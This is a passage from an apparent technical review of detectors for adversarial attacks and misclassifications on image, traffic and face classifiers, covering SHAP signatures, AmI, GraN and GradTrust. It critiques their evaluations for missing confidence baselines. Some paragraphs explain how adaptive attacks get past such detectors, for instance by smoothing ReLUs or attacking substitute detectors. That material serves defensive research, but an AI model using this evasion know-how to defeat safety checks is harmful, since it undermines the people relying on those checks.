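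The study does not compare its detector with a baseline that uses only the classifier's confidence. If the saliency maps show gradients of the softmax probability p, their overall brightness depends partly on confidence, because these gradients contain the factor p(1 − p). Some of the detector's performance could therefore come from confidence.

It isn't clear that the saliency maps improved detection. Zhang and colleagues first tried a detector that received only the feature maps of the classifier's first layer. It caught 99.0% of adversarial examples, which is as good as or better than most of the results with saliency maps. They added saliency maps to make the detector harder to attack.

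The reported figures allow a rough estimate of how many ordinary errors the detector misses. The CIFAR-10 classifier had a test accuracy of 81.32%, so it misclassified 1,868 of the 10,000 clean test images. The detector trained on FGSM accepted 98% of the clean images and rejected about 200. Even if all 200 were misclassified, the detector accepted about nine in ten of the classifier's ordinary errors. Accepting them was correct for the task it was trained on, since the images were clean. But anyone using it to catch wrong predictions in general would miss nearly all of the mistakes that occur without an attacker.

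In *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* (2020), Ye, Chen and colleagues later combined saliency maps with added noise and looked for inconsistencies. They tested this method on several datasets, including ImageNet, and reported that it was more general than an existing detector.

### Successors for network traffic and traffic signs

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (Sharma, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to intrusion detection, where a classifier labels each row in a table of network traffic as benign or malicious. The traffic came from 105 internet-connected devices in a test network, with 39 features per row. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. It is trained on the SHAP vectors of clean traffic, so it needs no adversarial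 examples for training. It flags a row if it restores that row's SHAP vector poorly.

On 10,000 clean and 10,000 adversarial rows per attack, the detector's AUROC was 0.9987 for FGSM, 0.9993 for PGD and 0.9986 for DeepFool. It raised 45 false alarms and missed 52 FGSM attacks, no PGD attacks and 96 DeepFool attacks. The only comparison is with an adversarially trained model, whose AUROC was between 0.969 and 0.995. The detector was not compared with a confidence baseline or an autoencoder trained on the 39 raw features.

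Sharma and colleagues' formula keeps only the SHAP vectors of malicious rows. If they chose the clean test rows in the same way, nearly all of those rows would have a high malicious score, which the attack is designed to lower. Suppose the classifier gives a malicious row a score of 0.99 and its altered copy 0.20. Because of completeness, the sums of the two rows' SHAP values differ by 0.79. The autoencoder could recognise the attack from this drop alone, which is also visible in the classifier's score. That shortcut would fail in real traffic, because ordinary benign rows also have low scores.

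A raw-feature baseline might do well for a different reason, by detecting unrealistic values. The attacks change the numbers in the table directly, and nothing in their formulas keeps the results realistic. For example, a column that records whether a packet uses HTTP could end up with a fractional value, which real traffic rarely or never produces. *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* (Maseno, Sun and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work that raises this general concern about attacks on traffic features.

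Sharma and colleagues also examined how the attacks change the ranking of features. The IAT column, normally the time between packets, rose from 33rd place on clean traffic to 4th under PGD. The SHAP values they print for FGSM and DeepFool are identical for all 39 features. Two different attacks are unlikely to produce identical values, so at least one of those columns is probably wrong.

Maseno and colleagues tested two recurrent networks that sort traffic sequences into ten classes. FGSM cut their accuracy from 96% to 61% for one and 51% for the other. Their detector uses two measures of how the explanation changes between an original input and its perturbed version: the overall drift in the SHAP values and how many of the most important features stay the same. A trained detector worked better than a fixed rule on explanation changes, although at larger scale the measures didn't separate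 the two groups perfectly. The comparison tests whether training a detector helps, but not whether SHAP values add anything to the classifier's confidence.

Computing the drift requires the original traffic or some other reference in its place, but the defender of a real network receives only the altered traffic. A defender who had both versions could compare them directly.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested NoiseCAM, which inspects a network's activation maps layer by layer, on images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. As a control, they used random noise with the same mean and variance as the adversarial noise. This was sensible because any disturbance may alter a map, and the random noise rarely changed the predicted class. NoiseCAM identified only about 53% of the adversarial inputs. Its responses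 to adversarial and other inputs overlapped heavily, which Pan and colleagues attribute partly to the images' low resolution and uneven lighting. They conclude that inconsistent explanations alone are not a reliable sign of an attack.

### Attacks that include the detector

None of the experiments above on SHAP signatures or saliency maps included an attacker who also tried to fool the detector. Fidel and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks to future work and remark that they would not be trivial, because the computation of SHAP values is not differentiable. An attacker normally follows gradients from the detector's score back to the pixels, and a non-differentiable step prevents this.

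For SHAP values of logits, the last-layer identity removes this obstacle because the attacker can replace the SHAP software with the formula w_cj × (hⱼ − h̄ⱼ), which has a simple derivative, and attack the detector like any other network. If the values explain probabilities, the attacker could train a substitute detector on the raw activations and attack that instead, although success against the substitute may not carry over fully to the real detector.

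Zhang and colleagues attacked their simpler detector, which uses first-layer feature maps, and fooled it and the classifier together nearly every time. They argue that existing attacks of this kind can't be applied directly when the detector also receives the saliency map, but they didn't test an attack designed for that detector. Yang and colleagues doubt that saliency maps protect the detector, because an attacker can alter the image to fool both networks at once.

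The attacker's difficulty may be only technical. In a ReLU network, the gradient of a logit stays constant as long as the same units are active. Its own derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so a standard attack has no gradient to follow when trying to change the saliency map. An attacker can avoid this problem by replacing the ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) warns about this false security, in which a defence looks robust because the attack couldn't optimise through it.

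They attacked simple detectors one at a time, using PGD designed to fool both the classifier and the detector's score. None of the detectors uses attributions, but one is a logistic regression on hidden activations, which makes it related to the SHAP-signature detector. The table gives the detectors' AUROC on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (another set of photographs in ten classes).

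| Detector under direct attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.027 | 0.091 | 0.016 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.030 | 0.083 | 0.370 |
| Separately trained verifier | 0.791 | 0.808 | 0.799 |

AUROCs this far below 0.5 mean that the attacked images generally looked safer than the clean ones. Activations were no more reliable than confidence on two of the three datasets. On STL-10 their AUROC was higher, but the logistic regression still caught none of the attacks at a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images. A detector with three hidden layers might resist attacks somewhat better than a logistic regression, but the identity gives no reason to expect that converting the activations to SHAP values would help.

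The verifier in the last row is a second network that starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on adaptive attacks, which target both networks. Its score is the probability it gives to the classifier's predicted class. It still accepted 57% of the attacks on CIFAR-10, and 96% when the attack limited the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. During training, Vashagh and Razavi-Far also used typical activation patterns of each class to create harder examples. The verifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.832 when they left out those patterns and fell to 0.010 when they left out training on adaptive attacks.

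## Comparing a face classifier with an attribution-edited copy: AmI

AmI, short for "Attacks meet Interpretability", needs no adversarial images for training, unlike a detector trained on SHAP signatures. It edits a copy of a face-recognition network so that the copy depends more on facial features people can name, and flags a photograph when the two networks identify different people. Tao, Ma and colleagues reported in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018) that AmI caught 94% of adversarial images. A few months later, Nicholas Carlini reported that it caught 0%. Much of the gap comes from which adversarial images each side counted.

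Tao and colleagues assume that a network recognises an ordinary face by features such as the eyes and nose. An attack hardly changes these features, so they can't have made the network give the wrong name. If the copy relies on them more heavily, it should stop giving that name.

### Finding the neurons and editing the copy

The classifier is VGG-Face, a widely used network that identifies people from photographs. For each of four attributes (left eye, right eye, nose and mouth), Tao and colleagues look for neurons that change when the attribute changes and stay the same when it does. They call these neurons attribute witnesses. For the nose, the search has three steps:

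1. Paste other people's noses into a photograph and keep the neurons whose activation changes by more than the median for their layer.
2. Paste the original nose into photographs of other people and keep the neurons whose activation changes by no more than the median.
3. Keep only the neurons that pass both steps.

They used ten photographs and found fewer than 20 witnesses per attribute in any layer, although the layers have between 64 and 4,096 neurons. The result is a fixed list of neurons for the trained network, whereas an attribution in the strict sense would give each neuron a share of the output for one particular photograph.

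The copy multiplies the activation of each witness by

ε + 1 − exp(−d/β)

where d is the distance of the activation above the minimum, in standard deviations, ε is 1.15 and β is 60. For d = 3 the factor is 1.20. A smaller β strengthens the witnesses more, and with β = 5 the factor is 1.60. The copy also weakens other neurons whose activation exceeds the witnesses' average. One that lies ten standard deviations above that average loses about 10%. In the pooling layers, the copy trims the edges of these neurons' maps and stretches the rest back to full size. Each change is small, but they accumulate from layer to layer.

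To check the witnesses, Tao and colleagues trained a small model to predict from these neurons' activations whether a picture contained the corresponding attribute. It was more accurate than a model that used a whole late layer of the network, for all four attributes on two face datasets. They didn't test a random set of neurons of the same size, either here or in the detector. Without that control, we can't tell whether the facial attributes matter or whether any moderate disturbance of the network would change the labels it gives adversarial images.

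### The reported detection rates

Tao and colleagues tested seven attacks, with 100 adversarial images for each. Five were targeted attacks, which steer the network towards a chosen person. These were a visible patch, a pair of glasses and three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The other two, FGSM and its iterated form BIM, were untargeted, so any wrong identity counted as a success. AmI's detection rate ranged from 85% for the glasses to 100% for one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. It incorrectly flagged 9.91% of clean photographs from the VGG Face collection and 8.97% from CelebA.

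The only baseline was feature squeezing, which smooths the image and reduces its colour depth, then checks whether the prediction changes. It detected 55% of the attacks and flagged 23.3% of the clean VGG faces. When each method's output is treated as a yes/no signal, the AUROC for separating attacked from clean faces is 0.92 for AmI and 0.66 for feature squeezing.

Such figures depend heavily on which attacks are tested. In a simpler version of AmI, the copy strengthened the witnesses but left the other neurons unchanged. This version caught between 76% and 100% of the Carlini-Wagner images, with false alarms on 2.33% of clean faces, but it caught no more than 19% of the patches and glasses.

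Tao and colleagues also left out the witnesses of one attribute at a time. The detection rate mostly fell by less than 5 percentage points, and they conclude that AmI is robust to the choice of witnesses. But the false-alarm rate rose from 9.91% to 18% without the witnesses for either eye, 21% without those for the mouth and 27% without those for the nose.

### Carlini's 0% and the re-evaluation

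*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concludes that it is not. The paper reports that AmI detected 0% of untargeted attacks, even when the attacker didn't know the detector existed. This is below AmI's false-alarm rate, so it would flag ordinary faces more often than these adversarial ones.

Carlini also objected that Tao and colleagues had not specified a threat model, which sets out what the attacker knows and how much they may change the image. They told him privately that they had meant each pixel to change by at most 0.01, or 1% of the brightness range. He notes that almost all earlier work allowed changes about three times as large, but his attacks succeeded within the smaller limit.

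Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, re-examined both results. With the published code and the default β of 60, they could not reproduce the detection rates for the four attacks in the table. They then changed β separately for each attack setting until the rates matched. "First" means the target is the first person in the network's list, and "next" means it is the person listed after the correct one.

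| Attack | Rate reported by Tao and colleagues | Rate with β = 60 | β that gives the reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first | 0.97 | 0.19 | 8 |
| Patch, next | 0.98 | 0.40 | 8 |
| Glasses, first | 0.85 | 0.36 | 19 |
| Glasses, next | 0.85 | 0.44 | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 0.91 | 0.66 | 12 |
| BIM | 0.90 | 0.61 | 14 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the original rates came from tuning β. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because adjusting β freely for each attack will probably turn up a value that gives the desired rate. Tao and colleagues say they chose β and ε on 100 clean images. The failure to reproduce the rates at the default setting is a more solid finding. It also means a user would need to know which attack to expect before choosing β.

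They object to how Carlini counted. AmI misses an adversarial image only if both networks give it the same wrong name, and Carlini's 0% detection rate covers only such images. The rate therefore had to be 0%, and it isn't comparable with the original 94%, which is a share of all the adversarial images in a test. But a defence has to withstand the images that attackers would choose, and every time he tried, Carlini found one that AmI missed. His result refutes the claim that AmI is secure, but it doesn't measure what share of attacks AmI would catch if nobody tried to evade it.

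With β = 5, AmI detected the images that it had missed with β = 60. Ma and colleagues take this to mean that AmI can still detect Carlini's attack. But the images had been selected because they passed the detector with β = 60, and the study didn't test an attacker who faces a detector with β = 5.

### What the 2025 extension measured

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, extended the work but were less optimistic, concluding that AmI's dependence on settings limits its practical use. They also published the number of images with each outcome, so readers can see the drawbacks of β = 5. The images come from running Carlini's code.

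| Original network | Edited copy | AmI's output | Images, β = 60 | Images, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | accept | 4,241 | 437 |
| Correct | Wrong | flag | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong | Correct | flag | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | Same wrong name | accept | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Different wrong name | flag | 6 | 1,320 |
| Total | | | 4,264 | 6,705 |

With β = 5, AmI flagged all 1,320 misidentified faces, but it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 faces that the original network identified correctly. The edited copy named the right person in only 437 of 6,705 cases, so it disagreed with the original on nearly every image. As a yes/no signal for errors, this detector has an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance. The correctly identified images are ones on which the attack failed, so the false-alarm rate on untouched photographs could differ, but Ma and Ye don't report it.

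The figures for β = 60 are hard to trust, although they look much better, with 10 of 13 errors flagged and only 10 false alarms. β affects only the copy, so the original network should misidentify the same images in both runs. If the 4,264 images are part of the 6,705, the β = 60 run left out 1,307 of the 1,320 misidentified faces, and Ma and Ye don't explain why. Their main comparison, 0% detection with β = 60 against 100% with β = 5, is based on three images.

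They also ran AmI on different operating systems with two software frameworks, Caffe and PyTorch. AmI caught none of four adversarial images with Caffe on Linux, two of four with PyTorch on a Mac, and two of three with PyTorch on Windows. These samples are tiny, and part of the variation comes from the original network, which misidentified two faces on Linux and the Mac but apparently identified them correctly on Windows, where there was then no error to detect.

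Ma and Ye unfairly criticise the original evaluation for using only adversarial images and so overlooking false alarms. Tao and colleagues did report false alarms on two collections of clean faces. The criticism applies better to the retuned settings in the re-evaluation, since neither paper gives a false-alarm rate for the β values between 8 and 19.

### Attacks on the attribution itself

AmI makes its copy from the network under attack, and any attribution is also computed from that network. An attacker who can change the network's output by altering the image may therefore be able to change the attribution too.

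*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019), by the group behind ABC, argues that an attacker would have to fool the classifier and also make the attribution resemble that of a normal image, which the group hoped would be too difficult. DeepFool, FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and PGD failed to do both in the paper's experiments. But none of these attacks tries to control the attribution, so their failure is little evidence that an attack that does would also fail. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) describes one such attack, ADV², which evades attribution-based detectors by giving an adversarial image an explanation similar to that of the clean image.

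Bhusal and colleagues measured the effect on their own detector, which compares logits and attributions before and after adding noise. They ran adaptive attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, targeting the logits, the attributions, or both. Every attack still fooled the classifier on all 1,000 images.

| Target of the attack, besides the classifier | Detector's AUROC | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.065 |
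| Logits | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Attributions | 0.75 | 26.21 |
| Both | 0.69 | 28.33 |

Controlling the attributions made the attack about 400 times slower. But an attacker short on time could ignore them, because an attack on the logits alone was nearly as effective and took a third of a second. This fits the closed form that Bhusal and colleagues derived, in which the change in the attributions follows the change in the output.

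After the attack on both signals, the detector's AUROC was 0.69, still better than chance, so the attributions gave some resistance. When the attack targeted the attributions alone, the maps of attacked and clean images overlapped by only 43%. Bhusal and colleagues cite work suggesting that completeness makes the remaining difference hard to remove, but a stronger attack might still lower the AUROC further. The interquartile-range score from ML-LOO fell from 0.68 to 0.59 on the same images, although the attack wasn't designed to evade it.

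Bhusal and colleagues also tested each signal separately against ordinary attacks. On ImageNet, the combination was clearly better than either alone, so adding the attributions to the change in the logits helped. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the attributions alone did about as well as both together. Neither test included the maximum softmax probability or the margin, and the classifier had labeled all the clean images correctly.

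### Disagreement about ordinary faces

Two networks can also disagree about a face that nobody has manipulated, for instance because it is blurred or half turned away. By Kalita and Singh's inequality, the predicted class can change only if the logits move far enough relative to the margin, whether the image is altered or, as here, the network is edited. Disagreement should therefore be most common among faces with small margins, which a confidence score identifies without a second network.

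Checking only whether the two models agree also discards information. Vashagh and Razavi-Far, whose verifier starts as a copy of the classifier, instead use the probability that the verifier assigns to the classifier's prediction, which they consider more informative. On clean CIFAR-10 images, their classifier was right 93.4% of the time and the verifier 85.7%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 7.7% of the images. Using the probability let them choose a threshold, and their detector rejected 5.6% of the images.

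To find out what AmI adds to confidence scores, a study would have to count ordinary errors separately. Suppose a network misidentifies 50 of 1,000 untouched photographs, and AmI flags 99 photographs, including 30 of the errors. All 99 flags are false alarms in a test of attack detection, but only 69 are in a test of error detection, since the other 30 caught errors. The natural baseline is to flag the 99 photographs with the smallest margins. If that catches 35 errors, AmI is the worse detector on its own, and only the added-value test could show whether it still helps when combined with the margin.

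None of the four papers on AmI made this comparison or reported a confidence baseline. Tao and colleagues count every flagged clean face as a false alarm, even if the network misidentified it. Carlini tested only adversarial images. Ma and colleagues, and later Ma and Ye, define every misidentified face as adversarial, so if AmI flagged an ordinary mistake, they would count it as a detected attack.

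## Gradient norms as error scores: GraN and GradTrust

Gradient-norm detectors use the original network, without the edited copy that AmI compares it with. They calculate how strongly the network's weights would have to change to raise its confidence in its own prediction. If the change is large, they flag the prediction as a possible error.

These detectors use the signal from which many saliency maps are made. Backpropagation starts with a derivative at the output and works backwards through the layers. A saliency map shows the signal that arrives at the pixels, while a weight gradient uses the signal at an intermediate layer. In a linear layer, the gradient for the weight w_cj, which connects neuron j to unit c, is

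∂L/∂w_cj = δ_c × hⱼ

where L is the loss, δ_c is the signal that arrives at unit c and hⱼ is the activation of neuron j. Multiplying each of these gradients by its weight and summing over c gives Gradient × Input for neuron j, with the loss as the output. Weight gradients therefore contain an attribution to the hidden neurons, although a norm keeps only their overall size.

### How GraN works

Lust and Condurache (2020), in *GraN*, expected wrong predictions to have larger gradients than correct ones. Their detector takes six steps:

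1. Run the classifier on the image and record the predicted class ŷ.
2. Smooth the image slightly with a Gaussian filter and run the classifier again.
3. Treat ŷ as the true label of the smoothed image and compute the loss, L = −ln p̃, where p̃ is the probability that the classifier gives to ŷ on the smoothed image.
4. Backpropagate the loss to every weight, as in training, but leave the weights unchanged.
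5. Add up the absolute gradients in each layer (the L1 norm), which gives one number per layer.
6. Combine these numbers in a logistic regression that predicts whether ŷ is wrong.

The smoothing is meant to remove the disturbance that caused the error. If the network then assigns the smoothed image to another class, the loss for ŷ rises and the gradients grow. Lust and Condurache found that smoothing improved the results but wasn't essential.

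GraN was tested on small convolutional networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, whose accuracies were 96.9%, 87.5% and 90.3%. The only baseline was LID, the detector based on distances to nearest neighbours. Both detectors were trained separately for each cause of error, on equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. The table lists GraN's AUROC first and LID's second.

| Cause of the error | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
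|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 0.933 / 0.974 | 0.893 / 0.873 | 0.919 / 0.835 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.940 / 0.963 | 0.892 / 0.817 | 0.878 / 0.808 |
| FGSM | 0.995 / 1.000 | 0.988 / 0.992 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| BIM, first version | 0.985 / 0.997 | 0.847 / 0.822 | 0.919 / 0.873 |
| BIM, second version | 0.992 / 1.000 | 0.997 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| JSMA | 0.958 / 0.993 | 0.994 / 0.988 | 0.991 / 0.978 |
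| Carlini-Wagner | 0.920 / 0.999 | 0.999 / 0.992 | 0.999 / 0.973 |

Unlike most of the detectors covered so far, GraN has separate results for ordinary errors. It clearly beat LID on SVHN and lost to it on MNIST. The AUROC difference of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 may be chance. The detector's test set contained only about 250 errors, a fifth of the 1,253 the classifier made, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.015.

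GraN also needs much less storage and computation than LID. On CIFAR-10 it stored 35 parameters, compared with about 307,000 for LID, and took 0.5% of the computing time. But Lust and Condurache didn't include Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, the maximum softmax probability, which needs even less.

### The confidence factor in the gradient

The missing baseline matters because the gradient contains the softmax probability. For the loss −ln p_ŷ, the derivative with respect to the logit of class c is

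∂L/∂z_c = p_c − e_c

where e_c is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. The last layer multiplies the hidden activations h by its weights to get the logits, so each of its weight gradients is (p_c − e_c) × hⱼ. The Euclidean norm of the whole matrix is then

length of (p − e) × length of h

With two classes, the first factor is √2 × (1 − p_ŷ), which is 0.14 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.57 at 0.6.

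GraN uses the L1 norm, which makes the link even closer. The predicted class contributes 1 − p_ŷ to the first factor, and the other classes together contribute the same amount because their probabilities sum to it. The first factor is therefore 2 × (1 − p_ŷ) for any number of classes, an exact function of the maximum softmax probability. The Euclidean norm also depends slightly on how the other classes share the remaining probability. In the introduction's example, the Euclidean factor is 0.43 for outputs of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and 0.42 for outputs of 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17. The L1 factor is 0.68 for both.

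Lust and Condurache recognise part of this. They write that backpropagation starts from the gap between the output and the one-hot class vector, and that this gap directly increases all gradient values.

Smoothing changes which probability enters the formula. Suppose the classifier labels a husky "wolf" with a probability of 0.95, but gives "wolf" only 0.30 on the smoothed copy. The first factor is then 0.1 without smoothing and 1.4 with it. This could catch a confident mistake that the original softmax probability misses. However, running the classifier on the smoothed image gives p̃ without computing a gradient, so a fair baseline for GraN would be a logistic regression on p_ŷ and p̃.

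The length of h might add information because the softmax probability doesn't determine it, and inputs with weak or unusual features may activate fewer neurons. But longer activation vectors also tend to produce larger logits and so higher confidence, which means the two factors tend to change the norm in opposite directions. As confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the first factor shrinks 100-fold. The length of h would have to vary on a similar scale to change the ranking much, which seems unlikely.

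Earlier layers have more to offer, but they also inherit the confidence factor. For two classes and any layer,

gradient of L = (1 − p_ŷ) × gradient of (z_other − z_ŷ)

The second term measures how sensitive the logit margin is to that layer's weights. Two predictions with the same margin can differ in this sensitivity, just as two inputs with the same margin can lie at different distances from the decision boundary. With more than two classes, the second term becomes an average over the rival classes, weighted by their shares of the remaining probability.

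A detector that uses a smoothed copy would have to divide each layer's norm by 1 − p̃ to isolate the sensitivity. GraN's logistic regression only adds and subtracts the norms, so it can't do this exactly. It could if it received the logarithms of the norms and of 1 − p̃, since division then becomes subtraction. Nobody seems to have tested whether the isolated sensitivity differs between right and wrong predictions.

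*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) offers indirect evidence from mislabelled training data, using the label recorded in the dataset instead of the predicted one. On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, the loss and the gradient norm both scored between 0.73 and 0.76. According to the paper, this is because fitting a label shrinks the gradient's size but not its pattern across the weights. If the same holds for predictions on new images, GraN discards the more useful part of the gradient when it reduces each layer to a norm.

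### Later detectors that use gradients

*GIT* (Lust and Condurache, 2023) extends GraN with several filters. Each filtered copy of the image gets its own set of gradient norms, and a second logistic regression combines the results. Lust and Condurache trained GraN and GIT only on images attacked with FGSM, then tested both on other kinds of error, using a ResNet and a DenseNet on each of four datasets.

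On ordinary errors, GraN's AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.93 and GIT's from 0.80 to 0.95. GIT was better in seven of the eight combinations, but by only 0.005 with the ResNet on ImageNet. Its advantage was larger on noisy images, where the filters can remove the cause of the error. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, GraN's AUROC was 0.73 and GIT's was 0.94.

GIT could detect ordinary errors after training on attacks, but training on ordinary errors did not teach it to detect attacks. With the DenseNet on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on ordinary errors was 0.872 after training on FGSM and 0.877 after training on ordinary errors. The version trained on ordinary errors scored only 0.53 on FGSM and 0.17 on DeepFool, which means it usually rated wrong predictions on DeepFool images as less likely to be errors than correct predictions.

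The classification tests again have no softmax baseline, but a test on object detection does. In that test, the network locates cars and other objects in street scenes and gives each a class score. Lust and Condurache replaced that score with their detector's estimate and measured the mean average precision, which rises when correct detections rank above false ones. It was 0.43 with the original score, 0.43 with the output on a smoothed image, 0.48 with gradients alone and 0.52 with gradients on a smoothed image. An ensemble of networks reached 0.49.

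This is the best evidence in either paper that gradients add something, since the smoothed output alone didn't help. But it doesn't isolate what gradients add, because the gradient detector learned from labelled detections, which the original score didn't use. A model trained on the full class scores might have improved on that score as well.

In *AdvCheck*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023) computed the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the activations in one hidden layer, instead of the weights, and trained a small network on these gradients. For CIFAR-10, they trained it on only 10 correctly classified images and 200 noisy, misclassified ones, and its AUROC was at least 0.995 for each of seven attacks. They also report that the network detects misclassified natural images.

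AdvCheck's small training set suggests a simple signal, and confidence is an obvious candidate. In one of the networks it tested, a ResNet for traffic signs, the chosen layer has 64 values and, in the standard design, feeds directly into the logits. The derivative of a logit with respect to that layer is then the row of weights for its class, which is the same for every image that gets that label. This derivative couldn't separate attacked from clean images with the same prediction, yet AdvCheck caught at least 95.8% of the attacks on this network. AdvCheck therefore probably differentiated the softmax probability, whose derivative contains the factor p(1 − p) in a yes/no task.

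The factor p(1 − p) is 0.24 at p = 0.6 and 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. It would also explain why gradients in another network were up to a thousand times larger on attacked images than on clean ones. Chen and colleagues compared AdvCheck with five detectors, including LID and ML-LOO, but none of them was a plain confidence score.

An older method uses both the direction and the size of the weight gradient. In *Gradient Similarity*, Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018) take the dot product of the test input's loss gradient and a training example's loss gradient, which approximates how much that example influenced the loss on the test input. They report AUROCs between 0.95 and 1 for adversarial inputs, and between 0.87 and 0.96 for some adaptive attacks on MNIST. However, if the loss uses the predicted label, the dot product still shrinks as confidence rises.

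### GradTrust

GradTrust measures how the last layer would have to change to favour other classes, rather than treating the prediction as true. Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks*, build a target vector with a 1 for each of the ten most likely classes after the predicted one and a 0 for every other class. They backpropagate the squared error between the logits and this target to the last layer's weights, then compute the variance of each class's weight gradients. GradTrust is the largest variance divided by the mean variance for the ten alternatives, and a high value means the prediction is probably right.

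The method compares gradients, but for a linear last layer the result depends only on the logits. The gradient for the weight between neuron j and class c is

constant × (z_c − t_c) × hⱼ

so its variance over the neurons is

constant² × (z_c − t_c)² × variance of h

The variance of h is the same for every class, so it cancels when one class's variance is divided by another's. It is unclear from the formula whether the gradients are squared before the variance is taken, but the activations cancel either way and only the exponent changes.

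Suppose a classifier has four logits, 10, 4, 3 and 1, and the target is 1 for the second and third classes and 0 for the predicted class. The squared distances from the target are 100 for the predicted class and 9 and 4 for the alternatives. GradTrust divides the first by the mean of the other two, which gives 100/6.5 = 15.4. If the second logit rises to 9, its squared distance becomes 64 and the score falls to 100/34 = 2.9, while the logit margin falls from 6 to 1. Both scores fall when the runner-up is strong, but GradTrust depends on the ratio between logits and the margin depends on their difference.

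GradTrust is therefore a confidence score that can be calculated without backpropagation. Any improvement over the margin would show that the logits can be combined in a better way, not that gradients supply new information. Such improvements are plausible, because rescaling the logits is known to help some ImageNet classifiers whose softmax probabilities rank errors poorly.

### GradTrust against the margin and log likelihood

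Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested 14 pretrained networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They report the area under the curve of accuracy against score percentile, where higher is better. The last column compares GradTrust with the better of the margin and the log-likelihood score.

| Network | Softmax | Log likelihood | Margin | GradTrust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 72.9 | 83.2 | 79.0 | 92.1 | +8.9 |
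| MobileNet | 77.9 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 93.4 | +9.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 79.0 | 85.4 | 83.9 | 91.8 | +6.4 |
| VGG-11 | 80.0 | 90.6 | 84.9 | 91.8 | +1.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.6 | 89.2 | 85.7 | 92.2 | +3.0 |
| ResNeXt-32 | 81.6 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 91.6 | +1.7 |
| WideResNet | 82.3 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 91.4 | +0.5 |
| EfficientNet-v2 | 91.5 | 71.4 | 85.1 | 93.6 | +8.4 |
| ConvNeXt-t | 88.2 | 79.2 | 90.7 | 89.1 | −1.6 |
| ResNeXt-64 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 89.2 | −1.9 |
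| Swin-v2-t | 86.1 | 86.3 | 88.8 | 87.5 | −1.3 |
| ViT-b-16 | 86.0 | 82.9 | 88.7 | 87.8 | −0.9 |
| Swin-b | 86.2 | 79.2 | 88.5 | 88.4 | −0.1 |
| MaxViT-t | 84.1 | 80.6 | 85.8 | 90.2 | +4.4 |

GradTrust beats both baselines on nine networks and loses to the margin on the other five. The rows run from the least to the most accurate network, and GradTrust's advantage mostly disappears among the more accurate ones. MaxViT-t is an exception. EfficientNet-v2 is at most a weak one, because GradTrust leads the softmax probability, the next-best score there, by only 2.1 points. GradNorm, an earlier gradient score designed for unfamiliar inputs, did worse than the softmax probability on all 14 networks.

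The log-likelihood column should match the softmax column but doesn't. The negative log likelihood of the predicted class, −ln p_ŷ, ranks predictions by confidence in exactly the same order as the softmax probability. Prabhushankar and AlRegib may have computed the score from the raw logits instead, or their measure may depend on more than the ranking.

AlexNet's result also suggests a problem with the measure. If the curve shows accuracy among predictions above each percentile, a classifier with accuracy a has an area of at most a × (1 − ln a), reached when every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one. The standard pretrained AlexNet classifies about 56.5% of these images correctly, so its maximum is 88.8, which is lower than GradTrust's 92.1.

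One possible explanation is that the thresholds are evenly spaced over the range of the score instead of over the images. A ratio such as GradTrust can take a few very large values, and most thresholds would then fall where only the highest-scoring predictions remain. The area would depend on the shape of the score's distribution as well as its ranking. The differences in the table, including the large gains on older networks, therefore need checking with the error AUROC or the excess AURC.

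On the Kinetics-400 videos of human actions, GradTrust led by 3.8 to 5.1 points on three convolutional networks, but the margin score led by 1.4 and 1.1 points on two transformers. These results use the same measure, so they have the same problem.

Some of the confident errors with low GradTrust scores are hardly errors. Prabhushankar and AlRegib's examples include a laptop that the network classified as a notebook computer, images that contain both the labelled and the predicted object, and a few images with apparently wrong labels. Flagging these improves the measured performance, but a user gains little from having a person review them.

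### Adding a gradient norm to confidence

The closest thing to an added-value test comes from work on language models. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) estimate how much a model's probability p would vary given uncertainty in its weights. To first order, the variance of p is gᵀCg, where g is the gradient of p with respect to the weights and C is the covariance matrix of the weights. Nobody knows C for a large language model, so they replace it with the identity matrix, which reduces the expression to the squared norm of g.

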